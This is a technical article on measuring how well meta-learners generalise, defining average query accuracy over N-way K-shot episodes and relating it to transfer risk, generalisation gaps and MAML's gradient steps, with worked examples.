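# Measuring how well meta-learners generalise: average query accuracy over few-shot tasks

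## Few-shot tasks, support sets and query sets

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called a meta-learner, trains on many small learning problems so that it can learn a new one from very little data. Researchers most often test a meta-learner on few-shot image classification, where it receives a few labelled pictures from classes absent from its training, then classifies further pictures from the same classes. They usually measure how well it generalises by its accuracy on those further pictures, averaged over many new problems.

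Average query accuracy differs from ordinary test accuracy, which Hoppmann and Scholz illustrate in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) with a classifier that tells cats from dogs. Its developers train it on 80% of a collection of labelled photographs, check its progress on another 10%, and run one final test on the remaining 10%. The result estimates how well this particular network will classify other photographs of cats and dogs, but not how well it would tell cats from horses, because the collection contains no horses.

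Suppose the collection covers many kinds of animal but holds only ten pictures of each. The same split leaves eight training pictures per animal, which is too few to train a network properly from scratch. But telling cats from horses is similar to telling cats from dogs, since outlines, ears and noses matter in both. So it makes sense to treat each such problem as a task, a small learning problem with its own distribution of labelled examples, and to train across many tasks. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) write in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* that meta-learning "treats entire tasks as training examples".

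*Meta-learning algorithms for Few-Shot Computer Vision* (Bennequin, 2019) distinguishes meta-learners from ordinary learning algorithms by the mappings they produce. An ordinary learning algorithm produces a map from images to labels, while a meta-learner produces a map from a small set of labelled examples to a classifier, which then maps images to labels. A new image of a familiar class is therefore a weak test of a meta-learner. Testing one requires a new task, with some labelled examples to learn from and others to score the classifier on.

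### One task built by hand

To build a few-shot task, a tester starts with a pool of photographs whose classes were not used in training and draws five classes at random, such as beetle, fox, kettle, lighthouse and piano. The tester numbers the classes 1 to 5 in random order, so the kettle might become class 1 and the fox class 2. The tester then draws 16 different photographs from each class. One goes into the support set, the few labelled examples that the model may learn from. The other 15 go into the query set, whose labels the tester withholds from the model. The task therefore has 5 support photographs and 75 query photographs.

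The next step, adaptation, is any procedure that uses the shared model and the support set to produce a classifier for this one task. The classifier gives each of the 75 query pictures a label from 1 to 5, and the tester counts the correct labels. If 36 are correct, the accuracy on this task is 48%. Random guessing would get 15 right on average, or 20%.

A score of 48% is roughly what well-known methods of 2017 averaged on photographs in this setting. Finn and colleagues reported 48.7%, and Snell, Swersky and Zemel reported 49.4% in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017). With five support pictures per class instead of one, the two methods reached 63.1% and 68.2%.

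The example is called a 5-way 1-shot task. An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K support examples per class, so the support set holds N × K examples and chance accuracy is 1/N. An episode is one sampled task together with one sampled support set and query set. Drawing the same five classes again with a different photograph of the fox gives a new episode of the same task. The score may well differ, because with one example per class it depends heavily on details such as whether the fox is facing the camera. Average query accuracy is the mean of the query accuracies over many episodes.

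If foxes were labelled 2 in every training episode, a network could store that rule in its weights and answer training queries correctly while ignoring the support set. Shuffling the numbers between episodes prevents this, because only the support set then shows what "2" stands for. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a training procedure that permutes the label numbers after every update so that the network has no consistent mapping from category to label to learn. A network that has not yet adapted to a new task has no information about its numbering, and *Towards Understanding Generalization in Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (Guiroy, Verma and Pal, 2019) accordingly puts its accuracy at random chance on average.

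Papers use different names for these sets. In *Optimization as a Model for Few-Shot Learning*, Ravi and Larochelle (2017) drew a diagram in which every task has its own "training set" and "test set" and a larger "meta-training set" contains both, so a "test set" can be part of the training data. Larochelle (2018) reprinted the diagram in *Thoughts on Progress Made and Challenges Ahead in Few-Shot Learning*. Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification*, thought this confusing and used only "support" and "query" for the contents of an episode. Guiroy and colleagues write "target samples" where most others write "query set".

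### Separate classes, and the standard datasets

Researchers normally build training tasks and test tasks from different classes, whereas the cat-and-dog example split pictures of the same two classes. Ren and colleagues describe the goal as training on one set of classes, then producing classifiers for a disjoint set from only a few labelled examples of each class. If foxes had appeared in training, a good score on foxes might reflect earlier knowledge of foxes rather than the ability to learn from one picture. A third group of classes usually supplies validation tasks, which researchers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

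One labelled dataset can supply many tasks this way. For example, 64 classes give about 7.6 million different sets of five, though these sets overlap heavily and all reuse the same pictures.

Omniglot is the oldest and easiest of the standard datasets. It has 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and 20 different people drew each character once. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, trained on 1,200 of the characters and tested on the rest, adding copies of the drawings rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. Snell and colleagues counted each rotation as a separate class, which turns the 1,200 training characters into 4,800 classes. On 5-way 1-shot tasks, Vinyals and colleagues got 41.7% accuracy just by comparing raw pixels, with no learning, and 98.1% with their own method, which left little room for improvement.

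The same paper introduced miniImageNet, a harder test that would still fit in a computer's memory. It contains 60,000 colour photographs from the large ImageNet collection, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with 600 in each of 100 classes. On 5-way 1-shot tasks, classifying from raw pixels gave an accuracy of only 23.0%, barely above the 20% expected by chance, while the best version of the paper's method reached 46.6%.

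Some papers misreport the miniImageNet split. Vinyals and colleagues used 80 classes for training and 20 for testing, and printed the list in an appendix. Ravi and Larochelle later introduced a version with a different set of 100 classes. Snell and colleagues, who trained on that version, give its split as 64 training, 16 validation and 20 test classes. *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty* (2021) gives the same figures and notes that several versions exist. Finn and colleagues mistakenly gave the split as 64, 12 and 24, and credited the dataset itself to Ravi and Larochelle. Six years later, *Learning to Learn with Indispensable Connections* (2023) repeated both mistakes. The incorrect figures also add up to 100, so checking the total doesn't reveal the error. It affects counts of possible test tasks, because 20 classes allow 15,504 different sets of five, while 24 would allow 42,504.

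Two larger collections, tieredImageNet and Meta-Dataset, came later. TieredImageNet has 608 ImageNet classes, 351 for training, 97 for validation and 160 for testing, and the split is meant to keep related classes in the same subset. Meta-Dataset, which Eleni Triantafillou and colleagues released in 2019, combines ten existing image datasets, including Omniglot, ImageNet and collections of birds, aircraft and fungi. These datasets vary a lot in size. The flower dataset has 102 classes, split 71, 15 and 16, while the texture dataset has 47, split 33, 7 and 7. The numbers of classes and support examples also vary between Meta-Dataset's episodes, whereas the usual Omniglot and miniImageNet tests keep both fixed.

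### Where the episode came from

The episode in its present form goes back to Vinyals and colleagues, who rested it on what they called a simple machine learning principle: "test and train conditions must match". If the finished system will have to classify new pictures after a glance at a few labelled ones, then it should practise exactly that. Their training loop draws a small set of classes, then a support set and a batch of further examples from those classes, and changes the network's weights so as to predict the batch better given the support set. The next round uses other classes. (Their notation can trip up a modern reader. They use "task" for the distribution from which they draw sets of classes, where later authors mean the single problem drawn from it.)

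Their own method, matching networks, compares a query picture with every support picture and predicts its label from the support labels, counting those of similar pictures more heavily. Ravi and Larochelle kept the episodes and changed the learner. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory cell, to update the weights of a second network as it learned from the support set. They also added validation tasks, built from separate classes, for choosing settings.

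Episodic training and episodic testing were introduced together, but they are separate choices. A researcher can train a plain classifier on all the training classes at once, without episodes, and still score it on few-shot tasks. Vinyals and colleagues did this for a baseline that used features from a conventional classifier's last layer to match each query picture to its nearest support picture. It scored 36.6% on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet. Training episodes also don't have to match the test episodes. Snell and colleagues trained on 30-way episodes for their 5-way 1-shot tests and found that more classes per training episode helped. They suspected that the harder training task forces the model to make finer distinctions. Researchers can therefore use average query accuracy to compare systems trained in very different ways, provided they test them all on the same kind of episode.

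### Three kinds of meta-learner

What happens between receiving the support set and answering the queries depends on the method.

Gradient-based methods adapt to each task through brief, ordinary training on its support set. The best known is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), by Finn and colleagues. MAML begins every task with a copy of the same starting weights and adjusts the copy by one or a few steps of gradient descent, each of which shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the support set. The adapted copy then makes predictions for the query examples. During meta-training, the long phase of practice on many tasks, MAML adjusts the starting weights to reduce the adapted copies' error on query examples, so it favours starting weights that perform well after a little training. In a toy experiment in the paper, each task was a sine curve with its own height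 and phase, which the network had to recover from a few points. After MAML training it could do so even when all the points lay in one half of the range, while a network trained conventionally on the same family of curves overfitted badly.

Prototypical networks, by Snell and colleagues, do no training at all on the new task. A network $f$ turns each picture $x$ into a list of numbers, its embedding, and meta-training arranges these so that pictures of the same class land close together. For a new task the method averages the embeddings of the support pictures in each class $k$. The average $c_k$ is the class's prototype:

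$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i), \qquad p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert^2)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-\lVert f(x)-c_j\rVert^2)}$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of support pictures of class $k$. The second formula converts distances into probabilities, and the predicted class is the one with the nearest prototype. In a 1-shot task, the prototype is the embedding of the single support picture. Adaptation consists of taking five averages, or computing five embeddings in the 1-shot case, and leaves the network's weights unchanged. The weights also cannot store the label numbers, because renumbering the classes renumbers the predictions to match.

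The remaining approach gives the whole support set to a network as input. Today that network is typically a transformer, an architecture in which every element of a sequence can draw on the others. The sequence might alternate pictures and labels through all the support examples and end with a query picture, for which the network outputs a label. The network's weights don't change, and it uses the examples without any hand-written rule about averages or distances, so any learning happens in its computation on that one input. Earlier systems worked similarly with other architectures, and Ren and colleagues mention recurrent networks with an added memory and stacks of convolutions over time. A large language model does something similar when a prompt contains a few worked examples, even if it wasn't trained on few-shot episodes. Hoppmann and Scholz think this makes careful definitions more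 pressing. Large general-purpose models increasingly reproduce behaviour that once required a purpose-built training scheme, and it is hard to judge how much of it is genuine meta-learning while papers in the field often explain their performance measures informally, in figures and captions, and rarely define them mathematically.

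## The definition, term by term

Guiroy, Pal and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Meta-Learning Generalization with Activation-Based Early-Stopping*, do define their measure mathematically. They equate a meta-learner's generalisation with its average query accuracy, which they write as

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{target} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}_i \sim p(\mathcal{T}_{target})}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{T}_i\setminus S_i}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max f(x;\theta_t^i)=y\}\big]\Big]$$

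The term $\mathbb{1}\{\dots\}$ equals 1 if the network's highest-scoring class for the picture $x$ is the true label $y$, and 0 otherwise. The network predicts with the parameters $\theta_t^i$, obtained by adapting the shared parameters $\theta_t$ to task $\mathcal{T}_i$ using the support set $S_i$. The shared parameters are those reached after $t$ iterations of meta-training. The inner expectation averages over the task's examples outside the support set. The outer expectation averages over target tasks, the ones the meta-learner has to perform well on.

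In 2019, Guiroy and colleagues put the same idea mostly in words. They defined generalisation as "the model's ability to reach a high accuracy on a testing task" after optimising its parameters on a small support set, evaluated over several such tasks. Their formula takes a single expectation, over tasks, of the accuracy on a batch of query examples.

Neither formula shows an average over support sets, although the support set is random too. With every expectation written out, the definition is

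$$\mathrm{Acc}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}\sim p(\mathcal{T})}\;\mathbb{E}_{S\sim\mathcal{T}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{T}\setminus S}\big[\mathbb{1}\{A(S)(x)=y\}\big]$$

$A$ is the whole procedure that turns a support set into a classifier, $A(S)$ is the classifier it produces from $S$, and $A(S)(x)$ is the label that classifier gives to $x$. The three expectations, read from left to right, follow the order in which a tester builds and scores an episode.

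The missing expectation in the 2022 equation is probably shorthand. Sampling an episode draws the support set along with the task, so one expectation can cover both. Taken literally, though, the equation gives each task a single support set, and the score would depend on which photograph of the fox was in it. Other papers include this average explicitly. Vinyals and colleagues do so in their training objective, although they average the log-probability of the correct label. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* (Cao, Law and Fidler, 2019) comes closest to the full formula. Its "expected accuracy" averages over the classes in the task, then over the support set and the query example together.

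Excluding the support examples from the queries matters when the data are finite. A miniImageNet class has only 600 pictures, so without this rule a query could be a picture whose label the learner has just seen. In theoretical work a task is often a continuous distribution, where a new draw practically never repeats an old one, so the formula omits the exclusion. The formula also omits the size of the query set, which doesn't affect the expected accuracy as long as the classifier labels each query separately. Using 100 queries per class instead of 15 only makes the measurement less noisy.

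Some procedures need a fourth expectation because they can produce different classifiers from the same support set. For example, Guiroy and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a baseline by replacing the network's last layer for each new task, usually with a randomly initialised one, and then training the whole network on the support set. Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025) account for this variation in *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* by also averaging over the task-specific parameters, given the shared parameters and the support data.

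### The score belongs to a learning algorithm

In the formula above, each classifier $A(S)$ is used in only one episode, and only $A$ stays the same across episodes. The average score therefore measures $A$, which learning theorists call a learning algorithm. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner, 2026) defines the term the same way, as a function that maps a dataset to a hypothesis, meaning a predictor.

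For MAML, $A$ is the starting weights together with the loss, the number of gradient steps and the step size. For prototypical networks, it is the embedding network plus the nearest-prototype rule. A transformer doesn't build a separate classifier, but Woerner and colleagues point out that with a fixed support set it is still a function from queries to labels, so it implicitly defines a learning algorithm. The same formula therefore covers every kind of meta-learner.

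The formula treats the support examples as an unordered set. This does not matter for a learner that averages their embeddings, since the order does not change the average. But a language model's answer can depend on the order of the examples in its prompt, so its accuracy must also be averaged over orderings.

### Baxter's environment and Maurer's transfer risk

Averaging over a distribution of tasks is older than few-shot image benchmarks. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, which first appeared in 2000, Baxter (2011) supposed that a learner faces an environment of related tasks. A task is a probability distribution $P$ over pairs of inputs and labels. An environment is the set of all such distributions together with a distribution $Q$, now written $p(\mathcal{T})$, that determines which of them the learner is likely to meet. In an environment of character recognition, $Q$ puts most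 of its weight on problems like telling "A" from every other character.

However, Baxter did not score a learning algorithm. He scored a hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$, the set of predictors from which the learner will choose:

$$\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}_{P\sim Q}\Big[\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \mathrm{er}_P(h)\Big]$$

where $\mathrm{er}_P(h)$ is the expected loss of the predictor $h$ on task $P$. For each task, this picks out the best predictor in $\mathcal{H}$ (strictly, the lowest loss that predictors in $\mathcal{H}$ can approach) and then averages over tasks. There is no support set in it. A low value means that $\mathcal{H}$ contains good predictors for most tasks, but it doesn't follow that a learner could find them from five examples. If $\mathcal{H}$ contained every possible classifier, its score would be as good as possible and the learner would have no guidance at all.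 Baxter treated the search separately, with a theorem on how many examples a learner needs once it has its hypothesis space.

Maurer (2005), in *Algorithmic Stability and Meta-Learning*, brought the support set into the score. He started from the risk of a single predictor, which is its expected loss on new data from a task. Averaging this over training samples of a given size gives the performance of an algorithm on one task, and averaging again over tasks gives what he called the transfer risk. In the symbols used above, with $n$ for the number of support examples and $\ell$ for the loss, it is

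$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}\sim p(\mathcal{T})}\;\mathbb{E}_{S\sim\mathcal{T}^n}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\ell(A(S)(x),\,y)\big]$$

Maurer compared the transfer risk with Baxter's quantity for algorithms that choose the predictor in $\mathcal{H}$ with the lowest training error. The transfer risk is always at least as large as Baxter's quantity, because a predictor chosen from a sample can do no better than the best one available. A guarantee on Baxter's quantity therefore does not guarantee generalisation, since, as Maurer put it, "we may not find the optimal hypothesis from a finite future sample".

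Later theorists kept Maurer's version. *Learning-to-Learn Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased Regularization* (2019) uses the same quantity and the same name. In *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) use it for transformers that learn from examples in a prompt, and call it the $k$-shot expected risk.

To convert transfer risk to accuracy, we use a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The transfer risk is then the expected error rate, and the expected accuracy is one minus that. Baxter used this discrete loss for classification, and it satisfies Maurer's requirement that the loss be bounded. Liu and colleagues assume a loss that changes smoothly with the prediction, so their bounds don't apply directly to accuracy.

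Using accuracy rather than loss affects which differences show up in the score. Networks usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. Suppose one network gives the correct class in a 5-way task a probability of 99%, while another gives it 21% and each of the other four classes 19.75%. Both get the query right, but their cross-entropy losses are about 0.01 and 1.56. A meta-learner can therefore improve its loss a lot without changing its accuracy, and the ranking of two meta-learners by loss can be the opposite of their ranking by accuracy.

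The support set is also drawn differently. Maurer's sample consists of independent draws from the task, whereas an N-way K-shot support set has exactly K examples of each class. Five independent draws from a task with five equally common classes would include all five only 3.8% of the time. So 5-way 1-shot accuracy isn't quite one minus the transfer risk for samples of size five, even though the formulas look alike. Woerner and colleagues describe the balanced sampling correctly but use the notation for independent draws.

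### An example with two bell curves

We can't calculate these expectations exactly for most tasks, but we can for a very simple one in which each example is a single number. Both classes are normally distributed with variance 1, one with mean $-m$ and the other with mean $+m$, and they are equally common among the queries. The learner averages K examples from each class and assigns each query to the class with the nearer average. This learner is a prototypical network whose embedding leaves the input unchanged.

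The two support averages are $a$ (for the class at $-m$) and $b$ (for the class at $+m$). Each is an average of K draws, so $a$ is normal with mean $-m$ and variance $1/K$, and $b$ is normal with mean $+m$ and the same variance. The learner in effect splits the line at the midpoint $c = (a+b)/2$ and labels each query by which side it falls on.

The averages may come out in the wrong order. Their difference $b-a$ has mean $2m$ and variance $2/K$, so the chance that $b$ is larger, as it should be, is

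$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2m}{\sqrt{2/K}}\right) = \Phi\big(m\sqrt{2K}\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

A query may also land on the wrong side of the cut. The midpoint $c$ has mean 0 and variance $1/(2K)$. If the query $x$ comes from the class at $+m$, then $x-c$ has mean $m$ and variance $1+1/(2K)$, and the chance that $x$ lies to the right of the cut is

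$$q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+1/(2K)}}\right)$$

By symmetry, a query from the other class lies to the left of the cut with the same probability.

Because $a$ and $b$ have equal variances, $b-a$ and $c$ are uncorrelated, and for jointly normal variables this makes them independent. The query is independent of both, so the probabilities multiply. The learner is right if the order and the side are both right. It is also right if both are wrong, because the two mistakes cancel. Hence

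$$\mathrm{Acc} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

With $m=1$ and one shot, $p$ is 92.1% and $q$ is 79.3%, which gives an expected accuracy of 74.7%. The table adds a harder task, with $m=0.25$, and a task distribution split equally between the two tasks. The last column shows the ceiling $\Phi(m)$, the accuracy of someone who knows both class distributions and sets the threshold at zero.

| Task | 1 shot | 5 shots | Ceiling |
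|---|---|---|---|
| $m=1$ | 74.7% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| $m=0.25$ | 52.2% | 55.4% | 59.9% |
| Equal mixture | 63.5% | 69.2% | 72.0% |

The 74.7% is an average over very different outcomes. In about 8% of 1-shot support sets, the two examples are in the wrong order, and the learner gets 20.7% of queries right on average. In the rest, it averages 79.3%. On the harder task, the order is wrong more than a third of the time. A score computed from one support set could easily be one of these extremes, so the definition needs the expectation over support sets.

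The last column also shows how Baxter's quantity differs from Maurer's. Let $\mathcal{H}$ contain every rule that splits the line at one point, with either class on either side. For the mixture, Baxter's quantity is an error of 28.0% for any number of shots. Maurer's quantity, the transfer risk, is 36.5% for the nearest-average learner at one shot and falls towards 28.0% as K grows.

Cao and colleagues studied the same rule with embeddings of any dimension, assuming normally distributed classes that share one covariance matrix. They used Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only a mean and a variance, to bound the accuracy from below rather than calculate it exactly. Their bound rises with the number of shots and soon levels off, as does the exact formula here, but it is a very loose estimate of accuracy. For the task with $m=1$, it guarantees only 27% at one shot, which is worse than guessing,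 and it stays below 50% however many shots the learner gets.

### Support accuracy, gaps, learning curves and excess risk

Average query accuracy is easy to confuse with related quantities such as accuracy on the support set. In the one-shot example, each support point is its own class average, so the learner labels the support set perfectly on both tasks, including the one where it gets only 52.2% of queries right. Maurer similarly warned that nearest-neighbour rules make no errors on their own training sample but may still generalise poorly.

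In 2019, Guiroy and colleagues meta-trained First-Order MAML, a variant of MAML that omits second derivatives to reduce computation, for 100 extra epochs on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet. Its query accuracy on test tasks began to fall, while its loss on the support sets of those tasks, measured after adaptation, kept decreasing. A developer who watched only the support loss would have thought the model was still improving.

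The gap between training tasks and new tasks is another source of confusion, partly because researchers measure it in different ways. The obvious measure is the query score on training tasks minus the query score on new tasks. For their "meta-generalisation error", Hoppmann and Scholz first calculate each task's own generalisation gap, which is the loss on its query set minus the loss on its support set. They then subtract the total of these gaps over the training tasks from the total over the test tasks. Averages would be safer than totals when the numbers of training and test tasks differ. Wen and colleagues define the gap as the expected loss on fresh examples of new tasks minus the loss on the training tasks' examples that the learner adapted to.

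A learner might have error rates of 0% on support sets and 30% on query sets for training tasks, and 10% on support sets and 50% on query sets for new tasks. The plain difference between the query error rates is 20 points. Hoppmann and Scholz's version, taken per task, is (50 − 10) − (30 − 0), or 10 points. Wen and colleagues' version is 50 points. If the learner fitted the new tasks' support sets perfectly but did no better on their query sets, Hoppmann and Scholz's version would double to 20 points, while average query accuracy would stay the same.

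A small gap therefore isn't evidence of a good learner, since a learner that guesses at random has an expected gap of zero on every version. *Transfer Meta-Learning* (2020), which defines its gap much as Wen and colleagues do, nonetheless describes it as "a measure of performance of the meta-learner". The gaps are useful for diagnosis because a large one can reveal that a meta-learner has overfitted to its training tasks, but they have to be read alongside the query accuracy.

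A learning curve, as Viering and Loog (2021) use the term in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, plots performance against the number of training examples. Average query accuracy at a given K is one point on such a curve, averaged over tasks, so the 1-shot and 5-shot columns in the table give two points. *Generalization error for decision problems* (2018) distinguishes the learning curve, which averages over all training samples of a given size, from the error of one trained classifier and from the error of the best possible one. The paper uses a linear classifier fitted by least squares to show that these three need not converge, even with unlimited data.

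One point on a learning curve is weak evidence about the rest of it. Vinyals and colleagues fine-tuned a conventional classifier's features on the support set, then labelled queries either by comparing them with the support images or by training a small output layer. On 5-way miniImageNet, comparison was less accurate with one shot (36.2% against 38.4%) but more accurate with five (52.2% against 51.2%). More data can even make performance worse, and Loog and Viering (2022) devote most of *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* to such cases. Woerner and colleagues exclude these cases by calling an algorithm "valid" for a task only if its expected error never increases with more data and converges to the best achievable error.

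Hoppmann and Scholz call the effect of extra examples sample efficiency. Their formula uses the loss on the task's training data, although they allow any other task-specific loss in a footnote. The query loss is the better choice for few-shot learning, because the 1-shot learner in the example already looks perfect on its own support set.

Excess risk is the learner's error minus the Bayes error, which is the error of the best possible classifier for the task. In the example with $m=1$ and one shot, the learner's error is 25.3% and the Bayes error is 15.9%, so the excess risk is 9.4 points. On the harder task, the learner's error is 47.8% and the Bayes error is 40.1%, so the excess risk is 7.7 points. The learner gets far fewer queries right on the harder task but comes slightly closer to the best possible score.

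Woerner and colleagues define the learning curve as expected excess risk, then write that evaluating an algorithm on many episodes estimates it. That is incorrect as stated, because the average loss on query examples also includes the irreducible part. For the equal mixture at one shot, episodes would give an error of about 36.5%, of which 28.0 points are Bayes error. Calculating the excess risk requires subtracting the Bayes error, which nobody knows for real photographs. The mistake doesn't affect comparisons between two algorithms on the same tasks, because the Bayes error cancels in the difference. It would matter when comparing scores across datasets or treating the distance from 100% accuracy as the room left for improvement.

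Liu and colleagues also bound an excess risk, but they subtract the lowest $k$-shot risk that any predictor in their chosen class can reach, and that predictor must also learn from $k$ examples. Suppose the tester shuffles the labels in the two-class example, so that only the support set shows which class lies on which side. A learner trained on many such tasks could learn that the two class means always lie symmetrically around zero. It would then always put the boundary at zero and use the support points only to decide which class is on which side. With $m=1$ and one shot, this gives 78.8% accuracy, and no 1-shot learner can do better. Better meta-training could therefore recover about 4 points of the nearest-average learner's shortfall of a little over 9, but recovering the other 5 or so would require more examples.

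### What has to be fixed before the number means anything

The task distribution, $p(\mathcal{T})$, has to be specified first. Maurer recalled the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no algorithm beats another on average if every possible task counts equally. One algorithm can be better than another only relative to some uneven distribution of tasks. A result such as "63.5% average query accuracy" is therefore incomplete without $p(\mathcal{T})$.

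The number of classes, N, determines chance accuracy and much of the difficulty. Vinyals and colleagues' matching networks scored 98.1% on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot but 93.8% on the 20-way version.

K has to be fixed for testing, and it helps to report the training K too. Cao and colleagues found that a prototypical network trained with 10 shots scored 9 percentage points lower on 1-shot tests than one trained with 1 shot. If K varies between episodes, as it does in Meta-Dataset, the score also depends on how often each value comes up. *Learning-to-Learn Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased Regularization* accounts for this by drawing the sample size together with the task. Woerner and colleagues' general formula allows support sets of every size but assigns no probabilities to the sizes, so it doesn't yet determine a single score.

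The adaptation rule is part of $A$, so changing it changes what the tester is scoring. On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet, Vinyals and colleagues' conventional classifier reached 46.0% when they only compared its features, and 52.2% when they first fine-tuned those features on the support set. In gradient-based methods, the number and size of the steps are also part of the adaptation rule.

Finally, the tester has to decide how much each task counts. In the example, the learner scores 63.5% at one shot when the two kinds of task are mixed equally, but it would score 72.4% if nine in ten tasks were the easy kind. A tester can also weight tasks without noticing, for example by running equal numbers of easy and hard episodes with 150 queries in each easy episode and 50 in each hard one. Averaging the episode accuracies would still give 63.5%, but taking the fraction correct across all queries would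 give 69.1%.

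## How gradient steps enter the score

A tester has little to decide about adaptation with prototypical networks, because a given set of support embeddings always has the same averages. MAML and its relatives adapt by training, so someone has to choose the number and size of the gradient steps and which parameters they may change. These choices can change the score by much more than the usual gap between two published methods.

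### The inner and outer loops

For each task $\mathcal{T}_i$, MAML copies the shared parameters, so that $\theta_i^{(0)}=\theta$, and takes $T$ gradient steps on the support loss:

$$\theta_i^{(t+1)} = \theta_i^{(t)} - \alpha\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{S_i}\big(\theta_i^{(t)}\big), \qquad t=0,\dots,T-1$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{S_i}$ is the cross-entropy averaged over the support set, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The steps are full-batch, which means that each gradient uses all N × K support examples. The network then labels the queries with the parameters it ends on:

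$$A(S_i)(x) = \arg\max_c f_c\big(x;\theta_i^{(T)}\big)$$

At test time nothing else happens. The tester counts the correct labels, discards $\theta_i^{(T)}$ and starts the next task from $\theta$ again.

Meta-training adds an outer loop, which also uses the query labels. MAML computes the query loss $\mathcal{L}_{Q_i}$ at the adapted parameters of $n$ tasks and updates the shared parameters with a second step size, $\beta$:

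$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{Q_i}\big(\theta_i^{(T)}\big)$$

The query loss depends on where the path ends, but the update changes where it starts. The chain rule connects the two:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{Q_i}\big(\theta_i^{(T)}\big) = \Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(I-\alpha H_i^{(t)}\big)\Big]\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{Q_i}\big(\theta_i^{(T)}\big)$$

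$H_i^{(t)}$ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the support loss at step $t$. Each factor describes how a small change in the parameters before a step affects the parameters after it.

First-order MAML replaces the whole product with the identity matrix. It still takes the $T$ steps and computes the query gradient at the adapted parameters, but then applies that gradient directly to $\theta$. On 5-way miniImageNet, Finn and colleagues got 48.07% accuracy with this shortcut and 48.70% without it at one shot, and 63.15% with it and 63.11% without it at five shots. The shortcut made the network computation about a third faster. They suggested that ReLU networks are almost linear locally, so the second derivatives may be close to zero.

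The first-order shortcut sometimes lowers accuracy by several points. In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) ran the same code on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks, where first-order MAML reached 89.4% and full MAML 95.8%. They used full MAML's settings for the first-order version, so some tuning might have narrowed the gap.

Nichol and colleagues also explained why the shortcut works. They expanded both versions of the outer gradient in powers of $\alpha$ and found the same two leading terms. One reduces the loss before adaptation, averaged over tasks. The other makes gradients from different batches of the same task point in more similar directions, so a step that helps on the support examples also helps on the queries. The second term has weight $2T\alpha$ in full MAML and $T\alpha$ in the first-order version. The expansion holds only when $\alpha T$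 is small.

The outer loss needs examples that the inner steps have not used. In one experiment, Nichol and colleagues drew first-order MAML's final batch, which supplies the outer gradient, from the same data as the inner steps. On 5-way 5-shot Omniglot, performance did not drop until the fifth inner iteration, when the final batch began to repeat earlier examples. This drop did not occur when the final batch was separate.

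### An example with one parameter

Suppose each task is to predict draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean $c$. Across tasks, $c$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The model has a single parameter $\theta$, which is also its prediction, and the loss is half the squared error. If the K support examples have average $s$, each gradient step moves $\theta$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $s$. After $T$ steps,

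$$\theta^{(T)} = r\theta+(1-r)s, \qquad r=(1-\alpha)^T$$

The best starting point is $\theta=0$, by symmetry. From there, the expected squared distance between the adapted parameter and the true mean is

$$r^2+\frac{(1-r)^2}{K}$$

With one support example and $\alpha=0.1$, this error is 1.00 before any step, 0.82 after one step, 0.50 after seven and 0.99 after fifty. After fifty steps the model has almost copied its one example and does hardly better than it did before adapting. Doubling the step size to 0.2 lets three steps do as well as seven. With five support examples, the best number of steps is 17. All of these results start from the same $\theta$, so a score for $\theta$ alone has no meaning here.

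(The first-order shortcut does no harm in this example. The product it leaves out is the constant $r$, so it changes the length of the outer step but not its direction.)

### With zero steps, accuracy is chance

If $T=0$, the network has no information about the random class numbers, so its expected accuracy is 1/N, however good its features are.

Training with zero steps doesn't help either. *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (2021) describes a version of MAML that keeps the episodes but takes no inner steps. On miniImageNet it ended with a very high training loss and accuracy at chance, but on a synthetic regression problem it reached a low training loss. The paper leaves the cause open, but the random numbering of classes accounts for the failure in classification. No fixed labelling suits all the tasks, so the best an unadapted 5-way network can do is give every class a probability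 of 20%. In regression, a single curve may already fit many tasks fairly well, though this depends on the tasks. Nichol and colleagues point out that sine curves with random phases average to zero everywhere, so the best unadapted prediction is a flat line.

The zero-step score is therefore a useful baseline in some fields but known in advance in others. Finn and colleagues also tested MAML on a simulated running robot that had to learn from a little experience whether to go forwards or backwards. Its average reward was −51 before adaptation, 293 after one gradient step and 316 after three.

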